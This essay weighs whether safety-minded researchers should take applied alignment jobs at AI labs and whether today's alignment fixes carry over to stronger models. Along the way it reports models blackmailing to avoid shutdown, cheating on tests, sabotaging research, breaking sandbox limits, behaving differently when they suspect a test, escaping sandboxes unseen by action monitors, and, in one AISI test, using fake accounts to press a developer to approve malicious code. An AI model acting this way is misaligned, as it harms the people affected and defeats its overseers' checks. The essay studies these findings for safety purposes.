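In 2022, Jan Leike, John Schulman and Jeff Wu set out OpenAI's approach to alignment research and argued that aligning current models would help make later ones safer. They thought it would probably be very difficult to find a method that works however capable AI becomes, so they planned instead to align a model well enough that it could do alignment research faster and better than people, who would spend more time checking its work. Selling aligned models would also show them which methods worked in practice. For example, they had not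 learned from public benchmarks that some customers would find InstructGPT less creative.

They also listed ways the plan could fail. If AI changed abruptly, most lessons from models like InstructGPT might not be directly useful. The weakest model that could help with alignment research might also be too dangerous to use unless it was already properly aligned.

In 2023 Leike also argued that if researchers couldn't align even the models of the day, they should be more pessimistic about later ones, so success should make them more optimistic. That is right, but success may be weaker evidence than failure. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that later systems can be aligned with methods like today's. If they can, today's models have a 90 per cent chance of turning out well, and if they can't, the chance is still 60 per cent, because today's models are easier to align. Success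 then raises the 50 per cent to 60, while failure would lower it to 20. The tenth success of the same kind would add very little, so this argument gives a stronger reason to be among the first to try a method than to join a team that already uses it.

OpenAI made learning from products a general principle. *How we think about safety and alignment* says the company used to imagine artificial general intelligence arriving in one leap, but now expects a series of steadily more useful systems. If each system resembles the one before, the way to make the next one safe is to learn from the current one. OpenAI still calls lessons from earlier models "useful but not definitive" for future ones.

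By then Leike was at Anthropic, and early in 2025 he was worried enough to write an internal memo. Companies were using much more reinforcement learning, and some of the resulting models cheated on tests, lied, or blackmailed people in simulations to avoid being shut down. Leike (2026), in *Alignment is not solved*, says the memo aged badly. Anthropic runs an automated audit in which one model tries to get another to misbehave and a third judges the result. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, did much better on this audit than the models Anthropic had released in May. Anthropic had addressed the blackmail and similar behaviours by adding some example answers, some training prompts and synthetic data for the reward model. These behaviours fell to almost zero in September's model and stayed there.

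This shows that a fairly simple repair can last for a few model releases. It is weak evidence about systems whose work people can't check, and Leike doesn't claim otherwise. He says alignment is still "on easy mode" because researchers can read and understand what their models produce. Anthropic spent much of 2025 trying to supervise models on hard tasks without clear right answers, and made little progress.

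Anthropic now relies on transfer in its formal safety case. Its *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives experience with earlier models as one of four reasons to think its current models are unlikely to have severe, unnoticed misalignment. The company also lists the main weakness of this reasoning, which is that a model's abilities and tendencies might change suddenly with scale.

### Handing the research to AI

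Leike argues that people don't have to align superintelligence (AI far more intelligent than any person) themselves. They need a model that does alignment research as well as they do, and that they trust even more than themselves to do it well. Such a model could then work on its successors. By January 2026, Claude was writing almost all of his team's research code. In an informal poll, Anthropic's alignment managers said they would give up 10 to 25 per cent of their staff to keep their AI assistants.

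If this plan works, applied alignment work has large long-term value, because today's products are early versions of the automated researcher. But capabilities teams use these products too. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR estimated in November that AI was speeding up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. So the plan also depends on the company giving alignment enough of the AI labour.

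A reader replied to Leike that automated researchers might all make the same mistakes. Human scientists catch each other's errors partly because separate groups have different blind spots. If fifty human teams study whether a training method hides deception, a few will probably use a test that exposes it, whereas fifty copies of one model may all choose the same bad test. The reader added that researchers make small judgements throughout a project, such as which results to plot, so people can't check only a few risky steps.

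The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) has tested whether models would sabotage such research. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (Souly, Kirk and colleagues, 2026) describes simulations in which a model works as a research assistant inside an AI company. In a round of tests that included newer models, Claude Mythos Preview continued a sabotage attempt 7 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 4 per cent of the time, while Claude Opus 4.7 never did. These figures don't estimate how often the models would start sabotaging real research. Still, a company that plans to hand over thousands of research tasks to models would want to know why Opus 4.7 did better and whether the improvement will last, and finding out is applied alignment work that would clearly be useful later.

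### Aligning products and aligning superintelligence

The essay *Product Alignment is not Superintelligence Alignment*, from April 2026, argues that progress on Claude's behaviour has given much of the safety community a false sense of security. According to the essay, "alignment" originally meant the problem of building minds that would stay safe if they became far more capable than people. AI companies increasingly use the word for the easier problem of getting a model to do approximately what its users ask.

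The essay argues that product alignment gets more attention because it makes models more useful at once, companies can hire for it from their existing field, researchers can run an experiment and see the result, and funders find it easier to judge. It estimates that only tens of people worldwide work on what look like the main obstacles to aligning superintelligence. These reasons also bear on the first premise of the fungibility argument, because a company would most likely get work with quick, profitable results done anyway. If the essay is right, the most replaceable alignment work also tends to have the least long-term value.

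The essay's argument against transfer is about experiments. Researchers can repeat a test on today's models as often as they like, and a wrong theory does little harm. A superhuman system might know it was in an experiment and produce false data, or data designed to persuade the people reading it. If it were capable enough, one failed experiment could leave researchers no chance to run another. Another concern in the essay is that models may build their successors, and each step could lose whatever made the earlier model safe.

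A commenter suggested calling the two goals local and asymptotic alignment, and the essay's author agreed that the terms were clearer, though less catchy. A locally aligned system behaves well under the conditions its developers understand. With asymptotic alignment, people have reason to become more confident that the system is aligned as it does more work, including work on later versions of itself.

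Whether the risk of losing good behaviour stays constant or falls matters most over many steps. If each new model has a 5 per cent chance of losing its predecessor's good behaviour, the behaviour has about a 36 per cent chance of surviving 20 steps (0.95<sup>20</sup>). If the risk starts at 5 per cent but halves at every step, because each model is better at aligning the next, the chance of survival is about 90 per cent. The first model is the same in both cases, so testing it alone can't show whether the risk will fall.

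Some readers disputed the essay's standard, under which a system is not aligned if someone can use it to write code that breaks another model's safeguards and gets that model to do dangerous research. One objected that a good model might write such code to help people defend against it. Another thought society could use surveillance to stop people building dangerous AI, as it does with nuclear weapons, so prevention needn't depend entirely on the model's own refusals. A third pointed out that Anthropic already trains Claude to do more than obey customers, since it trains Claude to refuse or redirect some requests.

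The first of these readers also asked for evidence that current methods would fail on more capable models, since each new model might hold its predecessor's values more deeply. Someone else asked for evidence that the methods would work. The essay's author admitted that the essay didn't explain why each method fails, and left that for another post. The commenter who proposed the new terms believed that experiments might one day demonstrate asymptotic alignment, but that nobody could rely on such results yet and that the existing evidence was worrying.

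Neither side has shown how much of today's work will carry over. They also disagree less than the essay's title suggests. The essay acknowledges that product alignment might help, and Leike acknowledges that aligning superintelligence is unsolved. *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, adapted from a document for Anthropic's staff, also describes most current language models as pretty well aligned. The two sides mainly disagree about whether models that people can still check will be good enough at the kind of research that comes next. According to the essay, that research will look more like technical philosophy than like experiments with a score. Anthropic's trouble with unclear tasks in 2025 lends some support to the essay's doubts about whether models will be good enough.

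### When the model suspects a test

Applied alignment work seems to have succeeded quickly in Anthropic's recent models. The company tested them in a deliberately weakened sandbox, an isolated environment meant to limit what a model can reach. Claude Mythos 5 used credentials or files from outside the sandbox in 39 per cent of test scenarios. *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports a rate of 3.1 per cent for Claude Mythos 5.2, released in November 2026. Claude Opus 5.5 had a similar rate, 3.3 per cent, so the improvement was not limited to one model.

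But when AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2, the model considered in 96 per cent of cases that it might be in an alignment test, according to AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026). A model that behaves well because it suspects a test may behave differently at work, where it has less reason for suspicion. If *q* is the share of scenarios in which the model suspects a test, the rate that researchers observe is an average:

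Observed rate = *q* × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − *q*) × (rate when it doesn't)

Suppose *q* was also 0.96 in Anthropic's sandbox test, and the model never broke the limits when it suspected a test. All the violations then came from the other 4 per cent of scenarios, so the rate in those was 0.031 / 0.04, or nearly 78 per cent. If suspicion made no difference, the rate was 3.1 per cent whether or not the model suspected a test. The rate in real use could be even lower if the model breaks rules more freely when it thinks nothing is at stake. All of these cases are consistent with the 3.1 per cent figure.

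The 78 per cent figure is an upper limit, and probably far too high. A model can mention that it might be in a test and then act as it would have anyway. Anthropic therefore used tools that read a model's internal activity to look for cases where awareness of a test affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that Anthropic found such cases in 43 per cent of Mythos 5.2's audit transcripts, up from 35 per cent for Mythos 5.1. If awareness prevented every violation in 43 per cent of the sandbox scenarios, the rate in the rest would be 0.031 / 0.57, or 5.4 per cent, which is still far below 39 per cent. However, all three figures come from different tests, so neither calculation is an estimate of what Mythos 5.2 does in real use. As cheema points out, Anthropic says little about how much awareness changes the model's behaviour,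 or in which direction.

Researchers can measure how test awareness affects a model's behaviour by changing that awareness. For Opus 4.5, Leike's team removed a set of training data that had made the model more likely to notice tests. The finished model noticed tests less and also misbehaved less, which is hard to explain if awareness was causing the good behaviour. Leike concluded that awareness played a fairly minor part in the progress of 2025, but that was a year before Mythos 5.2. The question came up again after Mythos 5 acted against real people during an AISI test. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether training or test awareness was the reason, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

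Outsiders would need access to a model's internals to settle such disputes. Apollo Research (2026), which tests models for deception, argues that evaluators should be able to alter a model's internal activity during a test, as testers did with Mythos Preview. *where we are on evaluation awareness* describes Mythos acting on its awareness of a test without mentioning it in its written reasoning, so reading what the model writes is not enough.

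AISI's December results also suggest that monitoring will work less well on later systems. Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than the researchers had expected. For example, without writing down any working, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes. The previous best was about 6 minutes.

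AISI also told models to escape from simulated sandboxes while a monitor watched only their actions. Mythos 5.2 refused in 64 per cent of runs. When it did try to escape the weakest sandbox, it succeeded without triggering an alarm 45 per cent of the time, compared with under 15 per cent for earlier models, according to 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study. AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, and the monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated steps. Mythos 5.2 may be less inclined than Mythos 5 to break out of a sandbox but better at it when it tries, which makes it more important to know whether its good behaviour is real.

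Windows on Theory's *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (March 2026) argued that models become more aligned as they become more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. The blogger later accepted that models may look more aligned than they are, but thought the gap was limited because monitoring and tests still catch many problems. A critic replied that companies train away whatever misbehaviour they can see, so their models will come to look aligned whether or not they are. A detector kept out of training, as in the earlier example of the coding model, could help show whether a particular fix made a model more aligned or only made it look that way.

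### Fewer warnings, less effort

The person who proposed the model of a profit-seeking company also gave a reason to doubt applied alignment work that succeeds. In this second model, warning signs control safety effort much as a thermostat controls heating:

1. An AI system fails in a way that people outside the company can see.
2. Companies, governments and the public take the risk more seriously.
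3. Companies put more effort into safety, sometimes because new laws require it.
4. Visible failures become rarer.
5. Concern fades and effort falls, until failures become more common again.

A safety-motivated researcher who prevents visible failures makes other people less worried, so they do less safety work. Effort settles at the level that seems adequate for the failures people see. If a model's faults are hidden, that level may be much too low.

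This cancels more of her work when other people respond more strongly to failures. Suppose there would be 100 visible failures a year with no safety effort, and each unit of effort prevents one. If every remaining failure prompts 4 units of effort, the system settles at 80 units of effort and 20 failures. Safety-motivated researchers then add 10 units. Failures fall to 18, so everyone else supplies only 72 units, and the total rises from 80 to 82. Their response has cancelled 8 of the 10 added units. If each failure prompted only a quarter of a unit, it would cancel 2.

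Events in 2026 support the first half of the cycle. OpenAI moved staff and computing power to safety after the Hugging Face incident. On July 30, Anthropic reported three break-ins by its models. A month later, it described changes to its security and alignment work in *Improving our alignment and security practices* (2026). It traced the incidents partly to two alignment faults, motivated reasoning and a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task. Anthropic had described both faults in reports on earlier models, before they caused a public failure. It may already have been working on them, but it made these changes after the break-ins.

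AISI responded similarly to its own incident. It paused its riskiest cybersecurity tests in August and resumed most testing around the start of October, after adding real-time monitoring and tighter control of internet access, according to AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

There is much less evidence that effort falls again when failures become rare. The incidents are only months old, and no company is known to have cut back for that reason. Some of the new effort may also be hard to reverse. Once a company has built a monitoring system and written it into its rules, keeping it takes less work than building it did. OpenAI also shelved GPT-6.1 Astra before it could fail in public, though this was soon after the summer's incidents.

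Alignment staff also find failures that would otherwise stay hidden. Anthropic discovered the first three break-ins by searching about 141,000 transcripts of its models' work. The search missed a fourth, from January 2026, which staff noticed in August while collecting material for METR. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company then searched roughly 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious. With fewer people doing this work, the public might have had fewer warning signs even if the models had failed just as often. The thermostat argument therefore applies more to researchers who prevent failures than to those who look for them.

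Any benefit from warning signs has to be weighed against the harm they do. AISI asked Mythos 5 to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network and deliberately gave it internet access. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, the model took unauthorised actions that affected real people and organisations. In one case it used fake accounts to press a real developer to approve malicious code. These harms were limited, but nobody can choose in advance how much harm a warning sign will do. Suppose a larger incident would prompt reforms that cut the chance of a later catastrophe by 1 percentage point, but has a 2 per cent chance of becoming a catastrophe itself. Allowing it would do more harm than good.

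The benefit of warning signs could still be large if governments respond well. Greenblatt, a safety researcher quoted in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved*, thinks political will for international coordination and heavy investment in safety could reduce the existential risk from misalignment to 7 per cent, and calls the risk "very elastic to how much people try". Even so, the person who proposed the thermostat model considers preventing warning signs only a bit harmful, because small failures would probably lead companies to do the same work before larger failures occurred.

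The cycle also requires that people can still react after a failure. The proposal divides the future into three stages. At first, AI systems can't take over the world even if nobody restrains them. Later they could, but monitoring and other controls still stop them. In the last stage the controls no longer work, so only systems that are actually aligned are safe. A failure then would be a takeover, and nobody could respond with more safety work, so companies need to have done enough of it beforehand.

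This is why the proposer favours strong controls from the second stage on, but would rather companies didn't introduce them during the first, when they would suppress useful warnings. The proposer is unsure how long controls take to introduce and says the dangerous stage could begin soon. If a company needs a year to get its monitors working and that stage begins in six months, the monitors will be six months late even if the company starts today.

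## When safety-motivated applied work does more good than harm

The fungibility argument is strong for some alignment jobs and weak for others, so a safety-motivated researcher can look for the jobs where it is weak. Her work tends to do more good than harm when at least some of these things are true:

- The market doesn't reward the company for solving the problem.
- She would do the work differently from her replacement, in a way that matters.
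- The result will still be useful for later systems.
- The post gives her influence over a release, or knowledge that the public needs.

These conditions depend on one another. If the company would certainly get the same work done equally well without her, she adds no safety, however long the result lasts. She therefore needs to work on a problem the market neglects, or do the work significantly better than her replacement would. How much of her contribution lasts depends on whether the result carries over to later models. If she repairs a hidden fault that nobody else would have touched, but the fault returns when the company trains a new model six months later, she has achieved little. The value of her influence depends less on her own results, because persuading the company to hold back a dangerous model changes what happens to everybody's work.

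Sam Marks, the Anthropic team leader who debated these questions with Ngo, suggested testing his own research by asking how he would feel about publishing it. If every AI developer ought to know about a result, he probably didn't produce it mainly to put Anthropic ahead. In the comments on *What just happened?*, he admitted that he publishes less than he used to. Some of his work reveals private details of how Anthropic trains its models. Some makes models more commercially valuable, and to publish it he would have to argue with colleagues who want to win the race or who worry about speeding up competitors.

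A commenter on *PSA almost nobody is working on alignment* thought that people who make commercial models more honest learn a lot about supervising AI, and regretted that they don't publish what they learn. A company can use unpublished work in its next model without helping anyone make a rival's model safer.

### Three jobs compared

The table below applies the earlier formula to three jobs, using invented numbers. Here *p* is the chance that the company gets the work done without her, *a* and *a′* are the safety values of her work and her replacement's, and *k* and *k′* are the corresponding by-products. The value of the freed capacity, *c*, is 5 units in every row, and *r* is the share of that capacity that goes to capabilities.

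| Job | *p* | *a* | *a′* | *k* | *k′* | *r* | Safety gain | Capabilities gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tuning a chatbot's tone | 1 | 2 | 1.8 | 3 | 3 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 2 |
| Reducing test-faking in coding agents | 0.9 | 8 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 0.5 | 2.6 | 2.55 |
| Building tests for deception that may delay a release | 0.3 | 7 | 4 | −2 | −1 | 0.5 | 5.8 | −0.95 |

Users notice a chatbot's tone within minutes, and plenty of people with no interest in preventing catastrophe can improve it. A safety-motivated employee who works on tone therefore adds almost nothing to safety, and she frees someone else at the company for other work. Her job does net good only if a tenth of a unit of safety does more good than one unit of capabilities does harm. But tone can matter for safety, as the flattering version of GPT-4o showed. If she had realised that users were rewarding flattery and built a release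 test for it, *a* might be 5, and her safety gain would then be 3.2.

For test-faking, the two gains are nearly equal. In a discussion on *ceselder's shortform*, one participant argued that companies already want alignment work for commercial reasons, since customers won't buy a model that writes the expected test results into its code. Another partly agreed but doubted that work on preventing scheming, in which a model conceals its real aims, makes AI more profitable. That is why *p* is high for test-faking and low for deception. Whether the test-faking job is worth taking depends mostly on how she does it. If she only trains the model against the company's existing detector, as her replacement would, *a* falls to 6 and her safety gain to 0.6.

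The deception figures are based on a 50 per cent chance that the company's leaders act on a bad result. Her test adds 12 units of safety if they act and 2 if they ignore it, for an average of 7. Acting on the result also delays the release, which sets capabilities back 4 units, or 2 on average. The total effect on capabilities is slightly negative, so the job does good however much weight safety gets relative to capabilities.

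If the leaders always ignored bad results, *a* might be 2 and *a′* 1, with no delays. Her safety gain would then be 1.7 and the capabilities gain 0.75. If the company also used the test to reassure customers about a model it should have held back, *a* could be negative. The low *p* applies only to a test nobody at the company is planning. OpenAI now runs alignment evaluations that can block a model, so it would have someone else run them if she didn't. With *p* at 1, the safety gain is 3 and the capabilities gain is 1.5.

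*Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium*, the post that proposed the profit-seeking model of a company, also takes a mixed view of such tests. They can show people that a problem is real, but they can also catch it before it becomes a public warning sign. It considers the tests mostly good once AI systems are powerful enough to take over if unrestrained.

All the numbers in the table are guesses. The companies' behaviour supports the ranking of the jobs by *p*, but no study has measured the gap between *a* and *a′*, or the value of *r*. A *c* of 5 may well be too high, since one extra researcher of average ability probably saves a large company only a few hours a year. If *c* were 1, the capabilities gain from the test-faking job would fall from 2.55 to 0.75, and the job would look clearly worthwhile. It would look bad again if the by-product were much larger and her replacement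 couldn't have matched it.

### Advice for and against these jobs

In August 2024, 80,000 Hours substantially revised its advice on working at leading AI companies. It now advises against most jobs there, including research aimed at more powerful models and most roles in sales, marketing and operations, because their main effect is to speed up AI. But it thinks jobs aimed at reducing catastrophic risk can be among the best options for people who suit them, and it guesses that much alignment research reduces risk overall even when it also speeds up AI.

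80,000 Hours gives little weight to the argument that someone else would do the job anyway, partly because high salaries and fast hiring at AI companies suggest that talent is scarce. If the work is harmful, someone who is better at it than the next candidate does more harm. 80,000 Hours also says that the hope of influencing a company's culture shouldn't be a major reason for joining, and that people should be prepared to leave. The advice predates the incidents of 2026, which gave companies stronger commercial reasons to pay for safety.

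Remmelt Ellen objected that the 80,000 Hours job board links directly to the companies' own advertisements for these jobs, so people can apply without seeing the warnings. A staff member replied, in the exchange under *Why I think it's net harmful to do technical safety research*, that the organisation disagreed that this research was harmful, and that even a job outside safety could be the best step for some readers. Ellen suggested linking to the advice on avoiding harm beside every such job. A reader who trusts the job board may otherwise assume that somebody has already decided whether the job does good.

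One critic tells every software engineer who asks about joining a leading AI company not to do it. The critic's main worry is that most safety work at these companies either helps them build bigger models or gives them an excuse to do so, without addressing the hardest alignment problems. The critic is less worried that managers will force safety researchers to do capabilities work. The critic also doubts that one newcomer can change a company's direction. The newcomer would have to gain a senior position without adopting the company's outlook, then push against its financial interests for long enough to succeed.

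A commenter replied that this case fails if the companies have even a 20 per cent chance of aligning superintelligence, since raising it to 20.01 per cent would be an extraordinary achievement for one person. Another commenter asked what harm would come with the improvement. Suppose non-profit researchers, given enough time, have an 80 per cent chance of solving the problem, and their success doesn't depend on the company's. The extra 0.01 percentage points help only in the 20 per cent of cases where the non-profits fail, so they add 0.002 points to the chance that somebody succeeds. If her work also speeds up AI and lowers the non-profits' chance by 0.0025 points, that matters only in the 80 per cent of cases where the company fails, so it subtracts the same 0.002 points and leaves the overall chance of success unchanged.

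If the non-profits had only a 20 per cent chance, she could lower their chance by up to 0.01 points before doing net harm. So the disagreement is largely about where alignment is likely to succeed. Nobody can measure effects this small. The commenter who defended company jobs thought realistic numbers would clearly favour those jobs.

The safety researcher who argued that capabilities depend on serial time thinks the right person can do very good work at an AI company. An employee can believe her employer is wrong without needing a theory in which everything it does is well meant, and she has no duty to say untrue things in public to protect its image. But she needs firm views and the ability to resist social pressure. The researcher thinks people who struggle to disagree with a company while working there should work somewhere else. This is sensible advice, but people may not know how well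 they resist pressure until they have worked there for a year.

Geoffrey Irving, who worked on RLHF at OpenAI and led the development of Sparrow at DeepMind, later moved to the UK AI Security Institute. He wrote that technical safety work at the companies improves safety and also speeds up AI, and that he had hoped the benefits would outweigh the risks. He still thought the arguments for this were correct in many cases, but found them "uneasy to live in day to day". His unease suggests that someone can accept these arguments and still find it hard to keep doing the job, though it doesn't show that the arguments are wrong. Anyone planning to stay for ten years should consider that difficulty first.

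### Resigning or refusing

In September 2026, people who worry about AI argued over what employees should do if they think their company is causing harm. One post urged them to refuse the work they think is wrong instead of resigning, and let the company decide whether to fire them. It argued that a dismissal would make a bigger story than a resignation, and that colleagues would see someone give up money for a principle. An employee who refuses also still holds a job that might otherwise go to someone with fewer objections.

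Several people doubted that a company would fire her. It could instead give her harmless work, keep her away from decisions and wait for a mistake that justified firing her. Others thought resigning sent a clearer message, because anyone can check that a person has left. Staying while refusing some tasks is harder to verify and easier to rationalise. She may also not know which tasks to refuse, since much of the work helps both safety and capabilities.

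That month the engineer Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic over fears about AI, and the *Wall Street Journal* covered it. Evan Hubinger, a leader of alignment research at Anthropic, responded publicly that he put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade at more than 10 per cent, and that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence. The public might not have had this information if Coxon had stayed. A commenter warned that such coverage usually takes preparation with a journalist, so an employee who quits on impulse shouldn't expect it.

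### What influence is worth

Some evidence supports taking a job at an AI company for the influence it gives. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra after its alignment tests went badly, so the people who built and ran those tests affected a release. But nobody outside the company knows whether those people could have stopped the release of a model whose faults customers would never have noticed.

Safety staff may also learn less about what their company is building than they expect. One reader who replied to Ellen thought capabilities researchers might see more of it, and that leaders would find it harder to dismiss warnings from people who aren't paid to worry about safety. The critic who advises everyone to stay out is sceptical of joining a company in order to raise an alarm, because companies keep their most sensitive information for senior staff and a person who speaks out once will probably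 lose access. That person may also wait too long for evidence that would convince outsiders.

In October 2026 OpenAI dismissed three people whose jobs gave them the kind of knowledge and influence that would justify taking such a post. Tomek Korbak had helped find out why the written reasoning of OpenAI's Astra models had become harder to monitor, and was METR's technical contact for its investigation of the Hugging Face break-in. Jasmine Wang helped lead the company's work on safety cases. Mikita Balesni worked on alignment evaluations and took part in the Hugging Face investigation. Korbak, Wang and Balesni write in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that Wang coined the term "pacing", which a petition signed by 394 OpenAI employees then made popular. OpenAI also used the word in the title of its account of its training pause.

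OpenAI said it dismissed the three for a "breach of trust" after an investigation found that they had violated clear policies on handling sensitive information. According to ABC News, the company said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out", but did not explain exactly what the three had done. It also said it couldn't do its work without a high degree of trust. Forlini (2026) reported in *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* that OpenAI responded to their letter with an internal memo and a public statement.

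The three disputed this account. They said they had followed the working norms of the time and were not the source of a leak to The Information. Korbak said that talking to METR was his job, and that OpenAI had told him it fired him over how he communicated with them. The letter says Balesni took care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it with other companies. Balesni believed OpenAI had fired them for putting safety above its near-term interests. The three addressed the letter to the company's safety oversight bodies and warned that former colleagues had become afraid to raise concerns and work with outside experts.

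Outsiders can't tell which account is right without knowing what the three researchers shared and what the rules said. A company can have good reasons to protect sensitive information, particularly about models that can break into other organisations' systems. But whichever account is right, three experienced researchers misjudged the rules or found that the company no longer tolerated what it had previously accepted. Someone who takes a job for the sake of public knowledge should get the rules on outside contact in writing.

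The firings also don't prove that such jobs are useless. In August, METR published its findings on the break-in, more than a month before OpenAI fired the person who had been METR's technical contact. The firings also drew political attention, with twenty House Democrats asking Sam Altman to protect whistleblowers and keep the company's model pause in place until independent oversight existed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI whistleblowers and 'a slew of cybersecurity incidents'*). But the colleagues who stayed may speak less freely, which would reduce the influence of every safety job at the company.

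### Deciding honestly

Ngo objects mainly that conditions like these invite self-deception. The future could go in so many ways that a clever person can nearly always find one in which the job she wants does good. She might describe a task so narrowly that no customer seems to care about it, or count a friendly talk with an executive as influence. The salary and prestige encourage her to look for such reasons, and she may not notice she is doing it.

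Ngo gives himself as an example. Money, prestige and being close to power were a large part of why he joined OpenAI. While he was there, Altman argued that moving faster towards artificial general intelligence would make it safer, because companies would have less spare hardware for a sudden jump later. Ngo says he avoided even considering that Altman might be insincere. He changed his mind when he heard that Altman planned to raise enormous sums to build chip factories, which would create more of the hardware that Altman's argument treated as a danger.

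Ngo's remedy is for people to state publicly the beliefs behind their decisions. He thinks they should do this as individuals, because no one person is accountable for a group statement. He also thinks that if Dario Amodei had publicly discussed his intention that Anthropic would not advance capabilities, employees and outsiders could have responded better when the company began advancing them.

A researcher who takes the deception-testing job could write down that she expects the company to add one of her tests to its release checks within a year and to publish the results, and that she will leave if it does neither. She should choose conditions that outsiders can check, because confidentiality rules may stop her from revealing what happens inside the company. A promise to leave "if things get worse" wouldn't help much, because she would decide what counts as worse only after working there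 for a year.

Jan Kulveit argued that most people can't keep acting against money and status in a healthy way. Few of them decide to help cause a disaster for a large salary, but their beliefs gradually shift until the well-paid choice seems harmless or even helpful, and intelligence only gives them better justifications. Kulveit thought some people resist by letting their fear of catastrophe overrule everything else they want, which is bad for them and for their thinking. Another commenter said a capabilities job would probably pay ten times as much, but not dying was worth far more than a few million dollars. Kulveit believed this commenter could sensibly hold to that, but knew only some tens of people who could.

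Kulveit would prefer to change the incentives so that people don't have to sacrifice themselves. Ngo answered that he is writing for people who are already nearly able to resist, rather than trying to change most people. He thinks a few leaders who resist well would make it easier for others. This makes his remedy less useful as general career advice. A published commitment could still help an ordinary employee, because she would lose some status if she broke it in public.

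She can also reduce the financial pressure to stay by keeping her spending low from the start, so that she can afford to leave. 80,000 Hours warns that AI companies often reward people for staying, and that some employees remain longer than they think they should. *Assessing the impact of safety work needs equilibrium* suggests that people with high salaries consider donating, which does some good whether or not their work does. But large donations also give her a respectable reason to stay in a job that is no longer worthwhile.

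### Questions to ask an employer

A candidate can test each premise of the fungibility argument by asking the interviewer about past events, which are harder to make up than good intentions.

| Premise | Question | Answer that favours taking the job |
|---|---|---|
| The company would get the work done anyway | Who would complain if nobody did this work for a year? | No customer, regulator or product team would notice. |
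| Someone else would do it about as well | When did someone here last spend weeks checking a fix that already looked successful? | The team rarely has anyone to do this, but will give her time for it. |
| What she frees goes to capabilities | If this post stays empty, who can use its budget and computing power? | The company reserves them for alignment. |
| The added capabilities do more harm than her work does good | Which of the team's results do newer models still depend on? | The team can name some, and explain how it knows they still work. |
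| The added capabilities do more harm than her work does good | When did the team last delay a release, and who made the decision? | It has done so recently, over a fault that customers couldn't see. |
| The added capabilities do more harm than her work does good | What may she publish or tell an outside evaluator, and who has to approve it? | The company has written rules and will show them to her before she signs. |

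If the company reserves an unfilled post's budget for alignment, hiring her neither takes money from capabilities nor frees any for them. She should also ask the same questions of someone who has left the team, who has less reason to make the job sound attractive and may know whether the company kept its promises to the last person it hired.
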